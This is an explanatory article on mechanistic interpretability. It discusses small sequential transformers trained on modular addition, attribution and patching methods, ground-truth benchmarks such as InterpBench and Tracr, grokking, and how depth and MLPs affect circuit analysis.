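# Small sequential transformers as test models for circuit analysis: architecture choices and their effects

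## What transformers, circuits and attribution methods are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers its layers produce for a given input. Most of the field works on transformers, the network design behind today's language models. A language model has far too many parts for anyone to fully check an explanation of how it works, so researchers often try a new method first on a transformer with one or two layers and a task such as arithmetic. A small sequential transformer is a test model of this kind, rewritten as a chain in which each layer gets all its input from the layer just before it.

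The running example is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it keeps the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained transformers of this design and worked out the algorithm they learn. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues trained five more at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to test a method for drawing a network's computation as a graph.

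### One input through one layer

The model receives three tokens, [x, y, =], and has to give the answer at the third. If x = 50 and y = 70, the sum is 120, so the right answer is 7.

The model first looks up an embedding for each of the tokens 50, 70 and "=" in a matrix that holds one learned vector of 128 numbers for every possible token. It then adds to each embedding another learned vector that marks the token's position. Each of the three sums is the starting state of the residual stream at its position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and at any point it is just the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding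 a vector.

At the "=" position, the stream starts out the same on every input, because the third token never changes. Information about 50 and 70 has to reach this position through attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The model has four attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head reads all three positions and gives each a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of what it has read, passes it through a bottleneck of 32 numbers, and writes a vector of 128 numbers into the stream at "=".

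Nanda and colleagues found that in the trained model, "=" gives only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention to itself, so each head in effect splits its attention between the two numbers. The split depends on the head's table of 113 scores, one for each number the model can receive. If the table held 2 for the number 50 and 1 for the number 70, the head would put about 73% of its attention on 50 and 27% on 70.

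The MLP comes next and works on the "=" position alone. Each of its 512 neurons computes a weighted sum of the stream's 128 entries and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A second matrix turns the 512 results back into a vector of 128 numbers, which the MLP adds to the stream.

Last, the unembedding matrix reads the final stream and produces 113 output scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. The model's answer is the number with the highest logit, which should here be 7. With $r$ for the stream at "=", $h_j$ for what head $j$ writes, and bias terms left out, the whole computation after the embedding is

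$$r_1 = r_0 + h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4$$

$$r_2 = r_1 + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\, r_1)$$

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, r_2$$

The terms $r_0$ in the first line and $r_1$ in the second are the skip connections, which carry the stream unchanged past the attention heads and the MLP, respectively.

### Features, circuits and the ways to find them

A feature is a pattern in a layer's activations, usually a direction, that tracks some property of the input. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that the pattern causally affect what the model does. For example, in the addition model, Nanda and colleagues took a particular weighted sum of the 512 neuron activations and found that the wave cos(28π(x + y)/113), whose value depends only on the sum of the two inputs, accounted for 93.2% of the variation in that weighted sum. The model uses five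 such frequencies, and removing them reduced its performance to chance, which meets the causal requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues use the word "feature" more loosely, for every direction in the coordinate system their method produces, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

A circuit is the part of the network that produces a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The nodes are components (attention heads, MLPs) or features, and the edges are the connections that carry information between them. A circuit for modular addition could contain the embedding, the four heads, the MLP and the unembedding, and leave out the skip connection around the MLP. When Nanda and colleagues set that connection to zero, accuracy did not change. The loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the right answer, rose almost fourfold,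 from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, but it started so low that they judged the connection safe to ignore. Which parts of the network belong to a circuit therefore depends on how much error the researcher will accept.

The test just described is an ablation, which removes or overwrites a component or connection to see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and the choice affects the result. When Nanda and colleagues zeroed the attention heads, the loss rose to 24.3; when they zeroed the skip connection around the heads, it rose to 19.1. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7, so both ablations made the model confidently wrong. The skip connection around the heads carries only $r_0$, which is the same on every input, so replacing it with its average would change nothing. The zero ablation shows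 that the MLP depends on this fixed vector, which carries no information about x or y. Zeroing can also push a network into states that never occur in normal use, a risk that *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for such experiments, associates with zero ablation in particular.

Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, say [50, 70, =] and [50, 71, =], with answers 7 and 8, and copies one component's activation from one run into the other. If copying head 2's output from the second run into the first shrinks the gap between the logits for 7 and 8, then head 2 carries some of the information that separates the two cases. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Noising puts a "corrupted" activation into the normal ("clean") run to see what breaks the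 behaviour, and denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what restores it. The two can give different results. If two heads carry the same information and either one is enough, corrupting one does no damage, but restoring either one brings back the right answer.

Patching needs a separate run for every component. For the four heads and 512 neurons of the addition model that is 516 runs per pair of inputs, which is cheap here and expensive in a language model. Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with an estimate that, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula for a component $c$ with activation $a_c$, clean input $x$ and corrupted input $x'$:

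$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $L$ is the output the researcher is studying, such as the gap between two logits. The method multiplies how far the activation would move by the gradient, which is how steeply $L$ responds to that activation. If a neuron's activation would fall from 2.0 to 1.5, and the logit gap rises by 3 for each unit of that activation, the estimate is a drop of 1.5 in the gap. A version for edges multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at another component's input.

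The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one, which is often false. For example, if a ReLU neuron is switched off on the clean input, small changes to the neuron's input have no effect, so the gradient with respect to that input is zero. The estimate is then also zero, even if the corrupted input would switch the neuron on and change the answer. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true patching effects on the same edges and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates that tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. Such estimates are good enough for a first ranking of many edges but are poor evidence about any single edge. A common fix, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a path between two inputs.

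Direct logit attribution needs no second input. The final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so each logit splits exactly into one term per component. In the addition model, the logit for 7 is the dot product of the row of $W_U$ for 7 with $r_0$, plus that row's dot products with each head's output and with the MLP's output. If the MLP's term were 30 and a head's were 0.2, the MLP would directly contribute far more to the logit for 7 than that head would. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before the unembedding, so in models that use it, the split is exact only if the researcher holds the scale fixed at its value for that input.

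Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect the heads have through the MLP, which is a serious limitation. In the addition model, cutting the skip connection around the MLP stops the heads' output from reaching the logits directly, yet the model still gets every answer right. It fails completely when the heads themselves are removed, so their contribution runs almost entirely through the MLP.

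### Overlapping routes

In this example, information about x can enter the "=" position through any of four attention heads and then reach the unembedding either directly or through the MLP, which makes eight routes. In a deeper model, every attention layer and every MLP has a skip connection around it, so each one doubles the number of routes from the embedding to the output. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers often use for this work, has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs. Counting each of them as a single unit gives 2²⁴ routes, or about 16.8 million.

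What a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it, so every later layer can read it. Elhage and colleagues describe the connection between any two layers, however far apart, with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix with which the earlier layer writes and the matrix with which the later one reads. In a transformer with only attention layers, and with the attention weights frozen at their observed values, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens and split into one term per route through the layers. An MLP prevents this split because its ReLU acts on the sum of everything in the stream, so the effect of one route through the MLP depends on what arrived by the others.

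This complicates drawing a graph with a number on each edge, because head 2's influence on the logit for 7 could reasonably mean its direct contribution, its contribution through the MLP or the total, which are different numbers. One response is path patching, which, as *Unboxing the Black Box* explains, confines an intervention to a chosen path and leaves the rest of the network untouched. The researcher then has to decide which paths to try. In a graph of GPT-2 small with nodes for the embedding, the 24 layers and the output, 325 pairs of nodes could have an edge between them, and only 25 of those pairs are neighbours.

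### What "sequential" means

Bushnaq and colleagues take another way out, which is to write the model so that only neighbours are connected. Their method assumes a sequential model, one in which each layer is a function of the previous layer's output. In symbols, if $f^l$ is the full set of activations at layer $l$, then

$$f^{l+1} = F^l(f^l)$$

and no earlier layer appears on the right-hand side. An ordinary transformer fits this form once the residual stream becomes part of every layer's input and passes through to its output. At the 512 neurons of the addition model, for example, the layer has to hold the 128 numbers of the stream as well, because the final sum still needs them. The change affects only how one writes the model down. It computes the same function as before.

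The code that accompanies the paper, *rib (LIB)*, implements the same definition as a class named SequentialTransformer, a series of modules in which each takes the unmodified output of the previous one as its input. The software converts an already trained model, so a sequential transformer in this sense needs no separate training. The conversion doesn't change the computation, so the many routes remain. But each is now a path of short steps through the graph, and an attribution method has to measure only one step at a time.

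Two other common uses of "sequential" can cause confusion. In the first, a sequential model is a model of sequences, such as sentences or a customer's purchases in order. Nearly every transformer is sequential in that sense, including the addition model with its sequence of three tokens.

The second concerns the layout of a single transformer block. In the standard block, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, the MLP comes after attention and reads a stream that already contains the attention heads' output. Some transformers instead place the two side by side, so that both read the same stream and the model adds their outputs together. People call the standard layout "sequential" to distinguish it from this "parallel" one. The addition model has the standard layout, but a transformer with parallel blocks can also take the chain form $f^{l+1} = F^l(f^l)$, as long as each layer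 passes the stream on to the next.

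## Why start with a small model, and which task to train it on

An attribution method assigns a number to every edge of any network, and wrong numbers look as plausible as right ones. To tell them apart, a researcher needs ground truth, which is independent knowledge of how the network works. Researchers don't have this for language models, but they can have it for a small model trained on a well-chosen task.

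### What a small model makes possible

The modular-addition model has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run them all and measure accuracy without sampling error. Nanda and colleagues tested their models on every pair they had not used for training. Some of their analyses need the logits for every pair, such as rewriting the logits as sums of waves in x and y. By contrast, GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 125 trillion three-token inputs.

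Even here, a researcher can check the model's answer to every input and still be wrong about its circuit. Activation patching uses pairs of inputs, of which there are about 163 million, and zero ablation can create internal states that no input produces.

Knowing the algorithm helps more. Nanda and colleagues showed that their model adds numbers as rotations around a circle, and they found the same algorithm in four further training runs, with different frequencies each time. The algorithm describes most of the model's behavior, but not all of it. A formula built from the main model's five frequencies explains 95% of the variation in its logits, and 79 of the 512 neurons don't closely follow any single frequency. If an attribution method gives weight to one of those 79, we can't conclude from the algorithm alone that the method is wrong.

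Small models also take so little compute that researchers can train many of them. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep of 1,890 small transformers on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decay strengths. Repetition matters because a study of a single network may describe accidents of one training run, as Schiffman warns in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026). Bushnaq and colleagues nearly made this mistake when they compared the features from their method, the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), with those from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which activations vary most. On average over five models, LIB's first-layer features followed single frequencies more cleanly, but the breakdown by seed showed that the whole advantage came from one model. In that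 model, 13 of LIB's top 30 features followed a single frequency, compared with 5 of PCA's. In the other four, PCA did as well or slightly better.

The last reason is that finding a method's faults on a small model takes less computing. On GPT-2 small, one stage of LIB took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU for only 500 text sequences. A researcher who finds a bug or a false assumption on the addition model avoids spending that time. This only helps if the fault shows up on the small model, though. LIB did well enough on addition to be tried on language models, where it failed.

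### What a pass or a failure proves

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) introduced *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They argue that a method that can't recover accurate circuits in these models won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. They also warn that results on these models may not carry over to larger ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a larger model.

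Failing a test on a small model can be stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new methods would work on language models, that 95% of those pass a test on a small model, and that half of the rest pass it too. A pass then raises the chance that a method works on language models from 50% to about 66%, while a failure lowers it to about 9%.

A method's failure on a small model is strong evidence against it only if the small model is easier in every respect that matters to the method. The models in InterpBench may not be easier for attribution patching on edges, which did poorly there. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they scored perfectly. If so, the failure has more to do with how the models were trained than with how well attribution patching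 works in a language model. They also didn't test sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many more features than the layer has dimensions, because their models have too few features for a meaningful test.

A common objection to toy tasks is that researchers try many ideas on a task like modular addition and keep the ones that work, so the methods they keep may depend on what is special about addition, such as its small number of features. LIB, for example, assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. This is reasonable for a model that uses a handful of waves, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that it is false for language models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists oversimplified setups among the field's weaknesses but accepts that they are valuable as controlled testbeds. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*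 calls for more work on problems that matter and less on toy problems chosen to show how a method works.

The objection is correct about successes and is a good reason to give them little weight, but it doesn't make failures any less informative. The selection effect is also most harmful when no other test follows the toy one. Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB on an addition model, an image classifier and two language models in the same paper, so the good result on addition was not their only evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is pessimistic about most existing techniques because it finds that they struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. It recommends tying research to proxy tasks, whose results stop researchers from fooling themselves. A model with a known circuit provides this kind of check for the narrower question of whether a method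 finds the circuit.

### Four sources of ground truth

One option is a model that someone has already reverse-engineered, such as the addition model. Its weights come from ordinary training, and researchers can score their results against the known algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues did this when they measured how much of each feature's variation a single wave explains. But the known algorithm is itself a research finding and has gaps, such as the 79 neurons. The frequencies also change with the seed, so researchers have to work out part of the algorithm again for every new model.

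A second option is to write the algorithm first and build the network from it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a language designed around the operations of a transformer, into weights. Because the weights come from the program rather than from training, the researcher knows what every component does. But compiled models are less realistic than trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, that its features don't overlap, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. A method tuned on such a model could come to rely on the zeros, which would be useless in a trained network. *Tracr* acknowledges limits in expressivity, efficiency and realism, and describes it as unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way.

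InterpBench tries to combine a known circuit with realistic weights. Gupta and colleagues start from a program or circuit, assign each of its steps to particular attention heads or MLPs in a new transformer, and train the transformer to respond to interventions as the program does. The basic intervention is the swap used in activation patching. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one of its steps holds 3x. On the input x = 1, the program outputs 5. If the researcher replaces that step's value with 12, its value for x = 4, the program outputs 14. The transformer must also output 14 on x = 1 when the researcher replaces the activation of the component assigned to that step with its activation for x = 4.

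This method, interchange intervention training, predates InterpBench and has a loophole. It never touches the components that have no assigned step, so these can go on influencing the output. The strict version adds a penalty for that. With $H$ for the program, $L$ for the transformer, $b$ for the base input, $s$ for the input that supplies the swapped value and $y_b$ for the correct answer on $b$, the two losses are

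$$\text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; L_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; L_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $V$ is a step of the program, $\Pi(V)$ is the set of components assigned to it, and $U$ is a component with no assigned step. The first loss trains the circuit to respond correctly to swaps. The second keeps the answer unchanged when components outside the circuit are swapped. A third loss trains the transformer to answer correctly when nothing is swapped.

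Gupta and colleagues made 86 models in this way, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2. That circuit handles indirect object identification, the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Training usually took one to eight hours per model on a single GPU. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the required output every time on validation data. Components outside the circuit had little effect on the output in models trained with the strict penalty, but often affected it in models trained without the penalty.

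There is decent evidence that the new models are realistic. On one task that Gupta and colleagues plotted, the new model's weights had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained transformer, while the compiled model's weights did not. They also ran a circuit-finding algorithm on all three kinds of model and removed the parts it rejected. After that, the new models' accuracy followed the ordinary models' accuracy more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did.

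The strict penalty still allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, because a swap doesn't change a constant. When Gupta and colleagues set such components to zero, the output did change. An InterpBench circuit is therefore the true circuit under swaps and replacement by averages, but not necessarily under zero ablation. The known circuit also consists of whole heads and MLPs, so it can't be used to check the results of a method that looks for features inside them.

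The fourth option is a very small language model, which has no answer key. Bushnaq and colleagues used TinyStories-1M, which has one million parameters, eight layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and was trained on simple stories. Its architecture follows GPT-2, including layer normalisation, so it has complications that the addition model lacks. A researcher can measure how many edges can be removed before the model's predictions get noticeably worse, and can judge whether the features make sense to a reader, but neither test can establish that a circuit is correct. For the first test, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, a threshold they called arbitrary. TinyStories-1M needs less compute than GPT-2 small, so they could run the compute-heavy stage of LIB on 50,000 text sequences instead of 500.

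| Source of ground truth | What a researcher can check | How realistic the weights are | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineered model, as in Nanda and colleagues | Whether a method finds the known frequencies and the components that carry them | Ordinary training, on one narrow task | The answer key has gaps and changes with the seed |
| Compiled program, as in *Tracr* | Every component and connection | Mostly zeros, unlike a trained network | Methods may adapt to its peculiarities |
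| Model trained to match a circuit, as in Gupta and colleagues | Which heads and MLPs belong to the circuit | Close to ordinary training | The key covers whole components only, and may fail under zero ablation |
| Small language model, as in Bushnaq and colleagues | How removing edges affects predictions | Ordinary training on text | No answer key |

### What the benchmarks have found

A benchmark with known circuits can settle disputes that circuits found by hand leave open. Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main models in InterpBench. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) intervenes on the network's edges to see which matter, while subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which components it can switch off. Earlier tests had found these two about equally good, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench (p ≈ 0.0004). Plain attribution patching did poorly,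 which conflicts with the title claim of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, a paper that relied on circuits identified by people. The version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Small gradients could explain both results, because integrated gradients don't rely on the gradient at a single point.

More recent work uses the same models to examine how researchers score circuits. The usual score is faithfulness, which measures how little the model's output changes when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models. They swapped some parts of each known circuit for others, keeping its size constant, and scored the altered circuits. They then counted how often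 each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new inputs.

When replacement activations came from other inputs, the worse of two altered circuits got the higher faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. The errors were far larger with zeros. On one task, the score misranked the known circuit and an altered one in 71.7% of comparisons, and the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The InterpBench models' weakness under zero ablation may explain part of this. But Geng and colleagues also found an error rate of 55.6% with zeros on a language-model task, so the benchmark can't be the whole explanation. A researcher who selects circuits by faithfulness alone can discard the better one even when the search has found it.

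*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents another benchmark built on InterpBench. AI agents describe what the parts of a circuit do, and their descriptions are checked against the original programs. Earlier datasets of this kind, including TracrBench, a larger set of compiled programs, only tested whether a method could locate the circuit. None of these has become the standard. Barez and colleagues find that the field has no widely accepted benchmark and propose tasks with known circuits as one way towards one. However, they consider it an open question whether explanations of a network have an objective ground truth.

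### The running example in full

The addition model is the best of these starting points for a method that draws a graph of features. Its known algorithm is described in terms of features, which are waves of particular frequencies, whereas InterpBench only identifies components. Its weights came from ordinary training, and it needs attention to solve the task because it reads its answer at the "=" position. By contrast, *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) uses a modular-addition transformer whose output layer reads all three positions at once, so information can reach the answer without passing through attention.

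Modular addition is a limited test of circuit analysis methods. Nanda and colleagues note that a single circuit solves it, while larger models use many circuits for much harder tasks. Modular addition can't show how well a method works when circuits interfere with each other, or when a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

Bushnaq and colleagues specify their version as follows.

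| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | Input [x, y, =], output (x + y) mod 113, read at the third position |
| Layers | 1 |
| Residual stream | 128 numbers per position |
| Attention | 4 heads, each of width 32 |
| MLP | 512 neurons with ReLU |
| Layer normalisation | None |
| Data | 12,769 pairs, 30% for training and the rest for testing |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.001 with warm-up, weight decay 1 |
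| Batch size | 10,000 |
| Length of training | 60,000 epochs (passes through the training data) |
| Seeds | 5 |
| Result | 100% accuracy on training and test pairs for every seed |

With these dimensions, the network has roughly 226,000 weights, while the training set has only about 3,830 pairs. That is about 59 weights per pair, more than enough to memorise all the answers. The batch size is larger than the training set, so each epoch is a single update on all the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues also trained on the full set at every step, but stopped after 40,000 epochs.

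Bushnaq and colleagues trained on the first 30% of the sequences. Anyone who rebuilds the model should shuffle the list before splitting it, because the first 30% of a list in numerical order would contain only pairs in which x is below 34.

A smaller modulus isn't always easier to learn. Schiffman trained transformers with different moduli and found that those with 17, 13 or 11 had not generalised after 50,000 steps. Among the larger values, models generalised sooner as the modulus grew. He estimated the threshold for generalisation in his design at about 21. A modulus of 113 is well above that, and there are still few enough inputs to enumerate.

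### Grokking, and when training has finished

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the model quickly got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking. Bushnaq and colleagues' five models grokked about a third of the way through their 60,000 epochs.

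The model builds its circuit gradually, and the circuit is in place well before test accuracy suddenly jumps. Nanda and colleagues tracked this with two measurements. In one, they removed the five important frequencies from the logits and checked how much worse the model did on its training pairs. In the other, they kept only those frequencies. Up to epoch 1,400, the model memorised the training pairs without using the frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, even for pairs it had already memorised, while test accuracy stayed low. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution faded, and test accuracy jumped only then.

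Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so favours the general algorithm over a memorised table, which needs larger weights. Their models never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports that, for addition modulo 97, some runs without weight decay did generalise, but only after more than 500,000 steps, while every run with it did so within 6,000. The two findings may be compatible, since a run that needs 500,000 steps looks like a failure at 40,000. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), where one model learned addition and multiplication together, cutting weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed grokking on addition from about 13,000 steps to about 98,000. A researcher who changes weight decay therefore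 can't assume that the old number of epochs will still be enough.

High accuracy at one moment is weak evidence that training is over. In *Directions That Don't Drift*, training accuracy collapsed repeatedly in every version of the model. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* therefore counts a model as having grokked only when test accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations in a row. For the addition model, a researcher can set a stricter standard and require correct answers on all of the roughly 8,940 test pairs. Test loss and the total size of the weights should also have levelled off. While they are still falling sharply, the network may still contain parts of the memorised solution, and an attribution method would pick those up along with the circuit.

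Even then, the network can keep changing internally. Schiffman trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and measured how many dimensions of the activations he had to remove to reduce performance to chance. The models grokked at around epoch 800. By epoch 20,000, with weight decay still on, the number of dimensions had grown from about 15 to about 50, as the models spread the same computation over nearly all of the 26 available frequencies. When he switched weight decay off after grokking, the computation stayed compact. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a similar drift in attention. The heads became more alike around the time of grokking, with an average similarity of 0.995, which then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held.

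It is unclear how far this applies to the running example. The models of Nanda and colleagues used only three to five of the 56 available frequencies at the end of training, long after grokking, so continued weight decay doesn't always spread the computation out. The models of Bushnaq and colleagues trained for about 40,000 epochs after grokking, so there was plenty of time for such changes. It is safest to fix the stopping point in advance for all seeds, save one copy of each model soon after grokking and another at the end, and run the attribution method on both. If the two graphs differ, the circuit depends partly on the length of training.

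## Choosing the number of layers, the width and the sparsity of the weights

The addition model has one layer and a residual stream of 128 numbers, and it was trained with no limit on the number of nonzero weights. More layers let a model compute its answer in several steps, a wider stream gives its features more dimensions, and a limit on nonzero weights leaves fewer connections to trace.

### What a second layer makes possible

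Depth is easiest to study in an attention-only transformer, which has no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues begin with a model that has no layers at all. It looks up a token's embedding and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. With one attention layer, and leaving out biases and normalisation, the whole model is

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

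Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix and $A^h$ the table of attention weights for head $h$. The matrix $W_{OV}^h$ describes how the head changes a vector between reading it at one position and writing it at another. The factor to the left of each ⊗ describes movement between positions, and the factor to the right describes the change to the vector itself. The first term is the direct path, on which information stays at its own position (Id), and every other term is a path through one head.

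If a researcher records the attention weights on one input and holds them fixed, a deeper model also splits into a sum with one term for each path through its layers. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or takes the skip connection, so a layer with four heads gives five options.

| Layers | Direct path | Through one head | Through two heads | Through three heads | Total |
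|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | – | – | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 16 | – | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 48 | 64 | 125 |

A path through two heads behaves like a single extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If both heads attend one token back, the virtual head attends two tokens back. To test whether these paths mattered in a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues ran it repeatedly with the recorded attention weights. In one run they kept all head outputs out of the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In the next they inserted the outputs saved from that run, which added the paths through one head, and so on. The paths through two heads made little difference to the loss, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that such paths matter more in larger models.

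The second layer still mattered because it changed which positions the heads attended to. Path expansion with fixed attention weights can't show this effect.

The main example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head attends to "Lovelace" and predicts it. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can read, and it attends most where the two match. In a one-layer model, the key at "Lovelace" depends only on that token and its position, so it contains no information about the preceding "Ada" for the query at the second "Ada" to match.

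Two layers solve the problem. A head in the first layer attends from "Lovelace" to the previous token, "Ada", and writes information about it into the residual stream at the position of "Lovelace". A head in the second layer uses this information as its key, finds the match and copies "Lovelace" to the output. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output feeds into the second head's keys. In Q-composition it feeds into the queries, and in V-composition it feeds into the content that the second head moves, which creates virtual heads.

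One-layer models also copy tokens from earlier in the text. In the one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly did this. But these heads can only rely on what they learned in training about which tokens plausibly follow which. The induction heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where that knowledge doesn't help.

Induction heads are a hard case for gradient-based attribution methods. When nearly all of the head's attention is on "Lovelace", its softmax is saturated, so a small change to the key barely changes the attention. The gradient is then close to zero, and the first "Ada" gets a low attribution even though the head's attention to "Lovelace" depends on it. A one-layer model can have saturated attention, but it can't be used to test whether saturation makes a method miss a head in an earlier layer.

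Even a two-layer circuit is easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues first published a diagram in which the induction heads depended on a single head in the first layer. They later found a bug in their code, and the corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Some methods misrepresent how many sequential steps a model's computation takes. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained substitute for a model's MLPs whose features can write directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model of Boolean logic, with known ground truth, in which such transcoders can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. The substitute then behaves like the original but doesn't show the steps the model used to reach its answer. Detecting this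 error requires a test model with at least two MLPs that work in sequence.

### What is lost without MLPs

Attention-only models are easier to analyze because their only nonlinear step is computing where to attend. But they leave out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with the MLPs, so Elhage and colleagues expect that studying attention alone can explain less than a third of the parameters.

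An MLP in a one-layer model is still manageable to analyze. The input to each neuron splits into paths just as the logits do, and the neuron's effect on the logits is linear. In the addition model, each neuron receives one direct path and four paths through heads, applies its ReLU to the total, and raises or lowers each of the 113 logits by a fixed amount per unit of activation. With a second MLP, the researcher also has to work out how neurons in the first MLP affect neurons in the second, across a ReLU.

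Removing the MLP would make the addition model useless as a test case, because the attention heads affect the output almost entirely through the MLP. An attention-only model with fixed attention weights cannot solve the task, because each logit is the sum of a term that depends only on x and a term that depends only on y.

### A two-head circuit for choosing a name

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a simplified version of indirect object identification to see how small a circuit can be when a model learns only one task. In the original task, a language model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small performs this task using several classes of attention heads that pass information from layer to layer.

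Adhikari's version keeps only the names from the sentence. The input is a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a second marker. At the second marker, the model has to output the name that was not repeated. With six possible names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 sequences. The models have no MLPs or normalisation, and their residual stream has 8 dimensions, equal to the vocabulary size.

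A model with no layers gives each of the six names the same probability, about 17%. One layer with one head narrows the choice to the two names in the sequence but gives each about 50%. One layer with two heads, each half as wide so that the number of weights stays the same, is right every time. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70%.

One of the two heads attends to the two opening names and raises the logits of both. The other writes roughly the difference between the names, which raises the correct name's logit and lowers the repeated name's. If each of these effects had size 1, the correct name's logit would end at 2 and the repeated name's at 0. A single head can't produce both effects because it applies the same matrix to every name it attends to, so it can't add a name at one position and subtract it at another. The second head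 also writes a little in the direction of the sum.

Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the repeated name and to whichever opening name was not repeated, but this can be true only on average. In a one-layer model, the query at the final marker is always the same, and each key depends only on the name and its position. For any pair of opening names, the head must therefore split its attention between them in the same ratio, whichever one is repeated. Averaging attention maps over many inputs can make a head look more selective than it is.

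He also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. To see what the second head took from the first, he subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, values and keys in turn. Accuracy dropped by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys (60, 56 and 16 of the 60 sequences). The paper's abstract says that this model works mainly through queries and keys, but by these figures the queries and values matter most. The zero accuracy in the query test is worse than guessing, which suggests that the subtraction pushed the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

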